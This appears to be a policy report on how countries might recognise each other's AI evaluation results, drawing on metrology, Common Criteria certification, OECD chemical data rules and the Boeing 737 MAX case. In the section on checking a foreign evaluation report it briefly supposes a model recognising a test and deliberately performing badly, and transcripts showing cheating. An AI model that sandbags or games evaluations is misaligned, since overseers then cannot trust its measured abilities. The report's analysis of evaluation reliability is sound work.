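*The Case of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM)* (Cai, 2020) describes other help for poorer members. BIPM calibrates some standards free for member states, including those that can't afford the best equipment, and issued nearly 1,800 certificates between 2000 and 2019. It also trains institute staff, partly so more institutes can share the work of running the arrangement. More than 400 people from about 80 countries had taken part in the training by the end of 2019.

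### Size, costs and savings

In mid-November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* listed 262 participants and 26,448 capabilities. The database also held 1,290 key comparisons and 786 supplementary ones, which cover more specialised or regional needs. The participating countries produce about 98% of the world's GDP, according to Kuanbayev's *CIPM MRA* (2026).

Small institutes can join the arrangement, but capabilities are very unevenly spread. In March 2015 Europe's regional organisation had 10,737 of the nearly 24,000 capabilities then listed, and Africa's had 446. Cai reports that by 2020 only about 70% of the institutes that had signed listed any capabilities.

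Each institute normally pays for its own measurements. The pilot usually pays for the object and for organising the comparison, unless the participants agree to share these costs. In 2002 the consultancy KPMG estimated that the arrangement saved each institute about €75,000 for every other institute with which it would otherwise have had to arrange recognition separately. The total saving was about €85 million a year, according to BIPM. These figures are at best a rough guide, because they come from a survey of the institutes themselves and BIPM commissioned the study.

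A South Korean company was building two oil platforms for use in Russia, and their roughly 10,000 measuring instruments had to meet Russian requirements. The Russian institute accepted calibration in South Korea because both countries belonged to the arrangement. This saved $16 million, according to the South Korean institute, whose example Henson cites.

Success also kept the workload heavy for the largest institutes. Henson writes that their directors had expected this at first, but had not expected it to continue as more countries joined and measurements multiplied. A few leading institutes still ran most of the comparisons and reviewed many of the claims. Some committees therefore divided up the reviews, so that not every region checked every claim. The Network could face the same problem, since Britain and Singapore held most of the lead roles in its joint exercises.

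### Accredited laboratories

National institutes do only a small part of the world's measuring and testing. Ordinary laboratories do most of it, and there are too many of them for governments to compare one by one. National accreditation bodies assess these laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Among other things, a laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods suit their purpose and its equipment is properly calibrated.

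Since 2000, accreditation bodies have recognised one another's work through an arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). A government that receives a foreign test report can rely on the laboratory's accreditation body, which has passed an examination by its peers, instead of inspecting the laboratory. In October 2025 the arrangement had 121 signatories from 122 economies, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*. They had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories in 2024, according to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*.

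ILAC has since merged with a similar organisation for certification. The new body, Global ACI, began full operations on 1 January with its own recognition arrangement, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). The change isn't complete. Members had to postpone a new common mark for certificates while they registered it as a trademark, according to NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026).

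Accreditation could let a government with few testers use results from private AI testing laboratories abroad. Singapore has begun to accredit such laboratories at home. But an accreditor needs an agreed test method to check a laboratory against, and AI evaluators have agreed on one mainly for automated question-and-answer tests. A laboratory could also meet ISO/IEC 17025, which is a standard for how well laboratories work, while running a test that is irrelevant.

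### Agreement about the wrong thing

Every country accepts the same definition of the kilogram, but there is no such definition of "dangerous capability". One government may use the term for a model that can break into a simulated network by itself, while another may use it for a model that helps a beginner do something they couldn't do alone. Their evaluators could report very different results for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

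Measurement institutes have met a milder version of this problem with temperature. Their key comparisons use a practical scale adopted in 1990, which was designed to match true thermodynamic temperature as closely as was then possible. Better direct measurements of thermodynamic temperature have since revealed significant differences, and the Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) no longer considers the scale a close approximation. Laboratories that all used this scale could have agreed almost perfectly without noticing the differences.

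AI evaluators would likewise need evidence from outside the test. If ten bodies agree that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, they have established its score on those puzzles. To learn whether the score predicts real attacks, they would have to compare it with other evidence, such as what users achieve with the model in a controlled study or in actual incidents.

CCT records that participants in past temperature comparisons usually refused to treat the reference value as the true one. In several cases they described it only as a baseline for comparing laboratories. The committee now takes a middle position, treating the reference value as the best estimate of a quantity that the measurement procedure helps to define. AI bodies could likewise define their quantity as one model's success rate on a named test suite, with fixed tools and a fixed token limit. Governments could then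 agree on that rate even if they disagreed about how much danger it represents.

This works only if the settings are the same. If a fourth body found better prompts and got a success rate of 0.70, its result would be far from the other three by the formulas above. But if the aim is to measure the model's best performance, the fourth body is right and the others have underestimated the model. CCT also warns that distance from the other results is not enough reason to set a result aside. When measuring best performance, evaluators should try to reproduce the highest score instead of averaging it with lower ones.

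AI evaluators have started to borrow from measurement science. The most important step for validity in the Network's July 2026 guidance is explaining why the chosen tasks measure the intended ability, because laboratories cannot get that explanation by comparing their results.

Unlike BIPM, the Network has not yet published deviations for its members. Its third joint exercise came close, but the analysts compared settings rather than the bodies that ran the tests. To hold a proper key comparison, several members could run one open-weight model under fixed settings and report their scores separately. They could work at the same time on identical copies, so they wouldn't need the 18 months that a travelling weight can take. A closed model would be harder to use because the developer might change it during the comparison, and the bodies could mistake that change for a disagreement between laboratories.

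## Common Criteria: countries that issue security certificates and countries that accept them

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. A government that buys a firewall can't realistically inspect how it works inside, so it relies on a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), first agreed in 1999, governments accept certificates from each other's national schemes. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country can join without testing products itself.

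The Common Criteria website listed 18 members of each kind in January 2026:

- Issuing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States.
- Accepting: Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Britain, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia and Ukraine.

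Malaysia issues certificates while Denmark, a richer country, only accepts them, so wealth doesn't explain which countries are issuers. Seven of the Network's ten members issue certificates. Of the other three, Britain only accepts them, Kenya is outside the arrangement, and the EU takes part only through its member countries.

### One product from Bilbao to a foreign buyer

Panda Security, a company in Bilbao, wanted a certificate for a program that records how other applications behave and classifies them. A developer begins by writing a "security target", which defines the part of the product under test and lists the claims the laboratory must check. Many developers base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, but Panda didn't.

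The company sponsored the evaluation, and Applus Laboratories carried it out. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes this kind of work from experience at an American laboratory. Evaluators set up the product by following the developer's manual, test each claim, search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. They may find, for example, that a product offers nine encryption options when the security target lists twelve.

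The laboratory Applus finished its evaluation on 23 March 2018 and passed the product, according to the report by Spain's certifier, the Centro Criptológico Nacional, part of the country's intelligence service. A certifier reviews the laboratory's detailed technical report before issuing a certificate. It then publishes the security target and a certification report, but not the technical report.

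If a ministry in New Zealand wanted the program, it could accept the Spanish certificate without paying for new tests. It should still read the public documents, because the certificate covers only the claims in the security target, for one version of the program set up in one way. It would also need to check the date, because members move certificates to an archive after five years unless the certifier extends them.

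### How a country becomes an issuer

A country that wants to issue certificates has to show other members that its certifier is competent. Under the CCRA's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* (2004), a visiting team carries out a "shadow certification". The team studies the scheme's documents and then spends two weeks with the certifier, reviewing at least two evaluations. It can also interview the staff who handled them. The management committee, on which every member has a seat, votes on whether to admit the new issuer. Issuers then continue to assess one another's schemes.

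These audits examine how a certifier works. They are weaker evidence of agreement than a key comparison between measurement institutes, because the auditors don't independently test the same product to see whether they reach the same verdict.

Countries have moved from only accepting certificates to issuing them, and from issuing them to only accepting them, according to the notices in Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A dash means the notice gives no reason.

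| Country | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Left in 2015, returned as an accepting member in 2016, became an issuer in 2019 | Left because it couldn't fund the work adequately |
| Britain | Stopped issuing in 2019 | Little demand, and better uses for the money |
| New Zealand | Gave up issuing in 2021, after sharing a certifier with Australia | Its status should match the effort it put in |
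| Poland | Joined as an accepting member in 2018, became an issuer in 2023 | — |
| Qatar | Joined as an accepting member in 2016, became an issuer in 2023 | — |

Accepting members get a wide choice of tested products without running a certifier or licensing laboratories. They also sit on the management committee and can help write protection profiles. But they can't certify their own companies' products, so those companies must go abroad for certification. Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria* suggested that issuer status could strengthen the local security industry. Accepting members also get less practice in judging evaluations, and they have to trust verdicts without seeing the laboratories' full reports.

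### Assurance levels and the 2014 revision

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which indicate how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. EAL1 means "functionally tested" and EAL2 "structurally tested". Higher levels require more evidence about the design and, at the upper end, resistance to more skilled attackers. Panda's program passed at EAL2, with an added requirement on how the company fixes flaws.

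Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. In September 2014, 26 governments limited recognition, with a three-year transition period, to certificates at EAL1 or EAL2 and certificates based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which could include requirements up to EAL4. Governments, developers and laboratories write these profiles together and specify the tests for each type of product. About ten countries and 10 to 20 developers joined each of the first groups to write them.

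The governments wanted to make ordinary products more secure without raising prices or delaying sales. They also wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and they wanted to spare developers from certifying one product several times against slightly different national requirements. Narrowing recognition was a sensible way to do this, because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluators' skill, and it is harder for a foreign government to know whether its own laboratories would have reached the same verdict.

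The United States has dropped assurance levels and tests every product of a given type against the same profile. Buyers can compare two firewalls more easily as a result, but Patel points out that they lose the graded depth the levels provided. Other countries still certify products above the recognised level. Germany's certifier prints a note beside the CCRA logo to show whether and how the arrangement covers each certificate, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

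### Deeper recognition in Europe

A group of European governments went further under their own agreement, SOG-IS. They recognised certificates up to EAL4 for all products, and higher levels in certain "technical domains", which SOG-IS (2010) describes in an annex. One of these domains was smartcards. The governments could trust each other's more difficult smartcard tests because they had already worked with laboratories and manufacturers to write detailed common guidance on how to do them.

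The EU has since replaced this agreement with its own scheme, the EUCC, which the European Commission adopted in 2024 and has applied since February 2025. The EUCC still uses the Common Criteria, but it is based on EU law instead of a voluntary agreement, so a certificate from one EU country is valid in all 27. American and European methods now differ considerably. Patel thinks they might converge, coexist with less mutual recognition, or split into separate regional systems.

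### Why Britain stopped issuing certificates

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. It argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less important, and that good security also depends on how developers design products and how quickly defenders respond to threats. Few British buyers or developers were asking for certificates. The NCSC concluded that running a national scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of its resources". It still accepts foreign certificates and promised to keep helping with protection profiles that interest Britain.

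Britain had the expertise to continue issuing certificates but had come to value this work less. It could rely on others at little risk because 17 other countries still issued certificates and its own specialists could judge what those certificates were worth. If all the capable members of the CCRA made Britain's choice, there would be no certificates left to accept, but that hasn't happened. New Zealand followed Britain, but Poland and Qatar brought the number of issuers back to 18. Hacking tests on AI models have far fewer possible suppliers, so relying on others for them would be riskier.

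### Cost, delay and software updates

An evaluation takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). Small developers may not be able to afford that. Patel argues that much of the delay is avoidable, because the tests for many products are public and developers could run them before hiring a laboratory. Seven of the nine kinds of failure Patel identifies come from decisions the developer controls. But this is the view of a former evaluator, and better preparation also costs money.

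Software updates are a more fundamental problem. When a developer fixes a security flaw, a customer can install the update and no longer run the certified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers know about. Certifiers can extend a certificate to cover minor changes, but this can be slow. Janovsky and colleagues found one extension, issued three years after certification, that covered fixes for three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

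They also used software to match certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities, leaving out smartcards because their makers rarely report flaws there. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after certification, and we can't blame evaluators for missing some flaws that others discover later. The other 41% may be more worrying because they were already public when the certifier issued the certificate. However, some matches are probably wrong, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws by then.

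Defenders of certification can point out that a certificate was never meant to guarantee a product without flaws. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, told Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, that a certificate covers the developer's stated claims and the evaluation process, not the product's security in general. Some evidence also suggests that stricter evaluations help. In the data from Janovsky and colleagues, products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, though not noticeably fewer of them. The correlation with severity was −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This doesn't prove that the evaluations caused the difference, because developers may choose the higher levels for products that were already safer.

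### Laboratories that developers pay

Developers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so a laboratory with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. Anderson and Fuloria reported in *Certification and Evaluation* that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many flaws others later found in products it had evaluated.

In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany disagreed with France over digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. They thought the French proposals were insecure. France wrote a protection profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to either accept the French design or challenge a laboratory that it had licensed itself, and it accepted the design. Governments that recognise each other's AI evaluations could face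 the same choice, since publicly rejecting one result may weaken confidence in all the others.

Critics often cite the card payment terminals that British shops used. Under the protection profile, tampering with one should have cost at least $25,000, but researchers did it easily, in one case with a paperclip. Anderson and Fuloria explain that a laboratory had evaluated the device but that it was not certified, although Patel says it was. The British certifier had never reviewed the evaluation, and the banks' trade association kept the results secret. The case is therefore better evidence of what can happen without a certifier than of a certifier's failure.

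Certifiers reply that they review each evaluation they certify, that laboratories also need accreditation, and that they can correct a weak laboratory without taking away its licence. These checks should help, but certifiers mostly see the evidence the laboratory has collected, so they may not notice if it stopped looking for new attacks too soon.

### A flaw in a certified chip

In 2017 researchers revealed a flaw, known as ROCA, that let attackers work out the secret keys of certain chips made by the German company Infineon. Some of the chips had certificates at high assurance levels. Estonia's identity cards used an affected chip that France had certified.

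In June an Austrian company sent a warning that reached all EU members. It named two affected products with German certificates and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonian officials didn't realise from the warning that their cards were affected. They found out in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Estonia isn't a member of the CCRA, but an accepting member could have the same problem, because a government can know that a product has a certificate without knowing which other products share its parts.

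Many certificates depend on the same few components. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found about a dozen that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. One mistake in evaluating such a component could undermine hundreds of certificates in many countries.

### National security exceptions

Members don't have to accept a foreign certificate for every purpose. The European SOG-IS agreement (1999) did not oblige them to recognise one if they were considering the product for protecting classified information. An earlier text of the CCRA also let members refuse recognition where national law or official obligations required it. In both agreements the exception applied only to the use in question, so a government could reject a firewall's foreign certificate for its intelligence service and still accept it for its tax office.

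These exceptions probably made the agreements possible, since few governments would let a foreign laboratory decide what protects their secrets. But they also mean that countries rely least on each other's certificates for the products where a mistake would do the most damage.

### What AI evaluation has in common with this system

Updates are an even bigger problem for AI evaluation, since developers can change their models overnight. Patel adds that the standard works best when evaluators can go through a list, such as the encryption methods a product supports. Testers have no such list for a machine-learning system's behaviour, and they discover many of its failures instead of specifying them in advance.

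Many AI products also depend on a few underlying models, much as many certified products depend on a few chips. If a government relied on a faulty evaluation of one of those models, it would need to know which hospitals and banks used the model in order to warn them.

Government evaluation bodies don't depend on developers' fees, but the same conflict of interest would arise if governments accepted reports from private laboratories that AI developers chose and paid.

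A national security exception would probably exclude much more in AI than it does for firewalls, because it could cover both hacking and biological weapons. Members might then have to accept each other's findings on fraud or Swahili translation but could ignore findings on the most serious risks.

Developers put up with Common Criteria evaluations largely because they want to sell to governments. In the United States, products for national security systems need certification against an approved profile. AI developers have no comparable reason to seek a certificate. But governments also buy AI models, and they could require test results before buying, without first passing a law that covers every developer.

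## Proposals to recognise AI evaluation results across borders

*Safer together*, the 2024 article that warned against relying too much on partners, also suggested that the Network's members could recognise one another's evaluations. One member's test result for a model could then "gain credibility across the entire network". The article does not specify which results governments would accept or what they would have to do with them.

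### The arguments and the agreements so far

According to the article, recognition would avoid repeated tests, save resources, and spare developers high costs and bureaucracy. The saving could be substantial for long hacking tests. Few governments currently ask developers for a test, so the burden on developers is light. It would grow if all ten members wanted to test an unreleased model in the last month before its launch. Each test would take up the developer's engineers' time and create another place from which the model could leak. A developer might therefore refuse ten separate tests but agree to one whose results all ten governments accept.

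Recognition could also help most governments, which can't test at all. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of the British institute. A country with no testers has no results to offer in return, so it would be relying on Britain rather than taking part in mutual recognition.

No government appears to have agreed to recognise another's AI evaluations. In September 2026 Australia joined a declaration by 22 countries calling for mandatory checks before launch, independent evaluation and the exchange of data on serious incidents. The declaration sets no common rules or penalties, according to an article on a Russian technology site, *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

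Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
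- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). None of the four aims would oblige a government to accept another's results. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations and very tight deadlines.

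### Test data, findings and decisions

A government could recognise the raw test data, the finding about the model, or the decision another government based on that finding. The table shows how much work each option would leave for the receiving government.

| What it accepts | Example | What it still does itself | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Records of 1,000 attempts at hacking tasks, with all settings | Interprets the data and decides what to do | Chemical safety studies |
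| Finding | "This model can break into a small company's network without human help" | Decides what to do | Common Criteria certificates |
| Decision | The developer must add a safeguard before release | Enforces the decision | EU authorisation of new medicines |

Test data are the most realistic place to start cross-border recognition, because a government that accepts them only has to trust the laboratory's work. If it accepts a finding, it also has to trust the laboratory's judgement about what the data mean. If it accepts a decision, it adopts another country's view of how much risk is tolerable, which few governments would do for hacking or biological weapons.

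### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Chemical regulators have accepted each other's test data since 1981 under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have also fully joined the system, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If a laboratory in one of these countries tests a pesticide by the OECD's methods and quality rules, the other governments must accept the study for their own assessments and can't ask for it to be repeated.

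The quality rules are called good laboratory practice. Governments wrote them after some of them discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies (OECD, 2015). The rules define who is responsible for each part of a study and require written procedures and an archive of the raw data, so that an inspector can trace a result long after the study ends. They cover how a laboratory works but not whether it chose a good test. The OECD's separate test guidelines set out the scientific methods, and a study must follow both.

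Each government inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. Inspectors from other countries check this work, normally every ten years. Two or three of them read the inspection programme's documents and then watch one full inspection.

A country outside the OECD first joins provisionally. It must accept data from the full participants, but they don't have to accept data from its laboratories until it passes an inspection visit. In the meantime, its officials can attend training and observe visits to other countries. A similar rule would suit a new AI evaluation body, which could use its partners' results while it learned to produce its own.

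The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemical safety programme, which includes this system, saves about €309.5 million a year after costs. Pesticides account for about €207 million. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million in total. They sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that without common rules, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests:

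2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million

The 35% figure comes from a survey of companies. The OECD calls it conservative, but if the true share were half as large, the saving on pesticides would be too. The programme spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

AI evaluators are unlikely to save as much, because testing one pesticide costs more than the American evaluation body's yearly budget and few governments currently repeat each other's AI tests. Most governments would benefit mainly from getting data on models they can't test themselves.

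A government that accepts a chemical study can still interpret it differently, ask for other tests or ban the product. Countries choose their own levels of protection, and their circumstances differ. A study showing that a pesticide kills fish may matter more to a country where farmers spray beside rivers. Governments could agree to a binding rule because they gave up only the right to demand that a test be repeated.

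An AI version would need agreed methods and inspected laboratories. The Network's best-practice document leaves out tests of agents and most other costly work, and nobody yet inspects the evaluation bodies. Good laboratory practice also excludes studies on people, so it offers no model for human uplift studies.

### Checking a report without access to the model

Suppose the British institute tests a new closed model and sends its report to a small evaluation body that had no access before release. With the developer's filters off, the British testers made ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and 300 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. With the filters on, only 20 succeeded. The testers conclude in the report that the public version gives attackers little help.

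Chemical regulators that receive a study from another country can consult the OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019). AI evaluators don't seem to have an equivalent, but the small body could make five checks.

It should first find out exactly which model version and safeguards the British testers used. After the release, it can compare the version name with the one on sale and send the public product some of the requests that the filters blocked in the British test. These checks would show if the report covered an early version or if the developer has since removed a filter. They would miss a change that didn't affect those requests if the developer kept the same version name. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal any change to them, but only someone who holds the weights can calculate it.

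The next check is how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The evaluation report should give the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and the time spent improving the prompts. If 24% of attempts had succeeded by 5 million tokens and 30% by the limit of 10 million, the success rate was probably still rising, so 30% is a minimum. This check shows whether a test had too few resources or too little time, but not whether the testers missed a better prompt or the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

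The small body should then ask for the transcripts, which are the complete records of what the model did, and choose a random sample to read. If a fault affects a share f of the transcripts, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Someone who reads 60 transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of all transcripts, but only a 45% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. A careful reader could find broken tasks, cheating, or refusals that the scoring software counted as inability, but not dangerous tasks that the testers never tried or runs that they left out. In tests related to biological weapons, the British institute might also have to withhold the most important passages.

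A repeat on an open-weight model would test the laboratory's methods. The British institute would run the same tasks on a model that anyone can download, and the small body would repeat them on an identical copy. If the British success rate were 22% in 400 attempts and the small body's were 17% in 200, chance could easily explain the difference. A rate of 12% at the small body would suggest a fault or an unreported setting in one of the laboratories. The repeat can't reveal mistakes that affect only the closed model, such as a badly chosen prompt or a misconfigured filter. Any flaw in the tasks would affect both laboratories' results. The British institute would also have to share some of its tasks, which it may not want to do.

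Finally, the report needs an expiry date, as Common Criteria certificates have. It might last six months, or until the developer changes the model or its safeguards, whichever comes first. This would stop a ministry from relying on an old result, but it would not help if someone found a way past the filters a week after the test.

If the report passes these checks, the small body has good reason to accept that the model can succeed in at least 30% of such attempts when its filters are off. It has much less reason to accept that the public version gives attackers little help. The transcripts show how the model succeeded, but where it failed, the testers may simply not have tried hard enough. Governments could therefore recognise findings of danger more readily than findings of safety.

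### What Europe accepted on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long relied on the authority in the country where an aircraft's maker is based. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validated the aircraft under an agreement with the United States, giving its own approval without repeating the whole American assessment. Since May 2011, the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects that the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

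The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so a false reading could trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346 people. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the European agency that MCAS was new or critical. The agency's experts therefore had little reason to examine it closely.

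An international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the American certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule was inadequate. Boeing had to analyse the parts it had changed and the areas they affected, but not how the whole aircraft worked together. The panel also asked whether poor communication had allowed MCAS to grow from "a relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one without a proper review.

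Too few FAA specialists worked on the new 737 MAX design, and they knew too little about its MCAS flight-control system, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA, and a review panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019). Boeing had also withheld key information from regulators and pilots, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). A foreign authority that saw only the American approval would not have known about these problems.

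EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. Its own review then took about 20 experts about 20 months (EASA, 2020). If they worked on it full time, that was about 33 person-years of work on one aircraft.

The review found a danger unrelated to MCAS. A failure in one wire bundle could have moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and EASA required Boeing to separate the wires before the aircraft flew again in Europe. The pandemic limited EASA's access to Boeing's simulator, and even this review relied on other authorities' tests for one type of failure.

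Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency would make its own assessments of American aircraft and be more involved, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*. EASA still works with the FAA but now does more of the examination itself.

### Aircraft and AI models from one dominant country

American companies build the most capable closed AI models, so other countries again depend on what the developer and its home government tell them. Evaluators may not test for a new ability they don't know about, much as EASA didn't examine MCAS. Frequent updates create a similar risk, because evaluators who test only what a developer says it has changed may miss how the new version behaves as a whole.

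But EASA had powers that most AI evaluation bodies lack. Boeing needed its approval to return the aircraft to service in Europe, so EASA could insist on information and design changes. Without a similar power, an AI body that distrusts an American result may have no way to get the model and retest it.

The panel's review damaged what AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the FAA's "long-established primacy". The American AI evaluation body never had that standing. It has also stopped publishing its research, so other governments have few recent American results to accept.

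AI evaluators have one advantage over aviation regulators because they can use many closed models as ordinary customers from the day of release. But they may find it harder to learn from accidents. Two similar crashes within five months led investigators to MCAS. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in 2026, Burnham could say only that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. If investigators can't tell which model the attackers used, they can't find out whether an evaluation missed something.

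### Risk tolerance, political pressure and missing decisions

Governments differ in how much risk they will tolerate. In the imagined British report, attackers succeeded in 2% of attempts with the filters on. One government may accept that rate, while another may worry that criminals can make thousands of attempts. Governments can avoid most of this disagreement by recognising only each other's test data, as they do for chemicals. Evaluators would then have to report the 2% and how they measured it, not just call the risk "low", which is a judgement other governments may not share.

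Political pressure on testers is harder to deal with. A government may want good news about its own companies, and it can order its evaluators to stop publishing. Companies can also control what others see. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Sharing transcripts would make it harder to distort a result, but would not help if a report is never published. Evaluation bodies could tell the Network in advance which model they will test and when they expect to report, so that partners would notice a missing report. The Network's secretariat could keep a list of these plans. *Safer together* considers placing the secretariat in one country, rotating it among members, or putting it inside an organisation such as the OECD. An international organisation would probably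 be the best choice for keeping the list, because no single member could quietly remove an entry, though *Safer together* warns that such organisations can be slow.

The strongest objection to recognition today is that hardly any decision depends on an AI evaluation. Chemical companies and aircraft makers need official approval, so they avoid repeating a test when another country accepts the first one. AI developers mostly don't need approval. Britain's AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

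Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that national regulators could use independent evaluations to decide whether to allow a model's release, and that an international agency would certify each country's system of regulation. Countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced AI chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, but it could hurt the countries that most need help, because a poor country that couldn't afford a certified system might also lose access to the chips it needs to test open-weight models.

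Existing regulators could use recognised results much sooner. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all G20 members backed an American-led approach in September 2026 that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. A banking regulator can often order banks to strengthen their defences but may have nobody who can test an AI model. If it agreed in advance to review those defences whenever a trusted evaluation body reported a large rise in AI models' hacking ability, a foreign test would lead to a decision without any new AI law.
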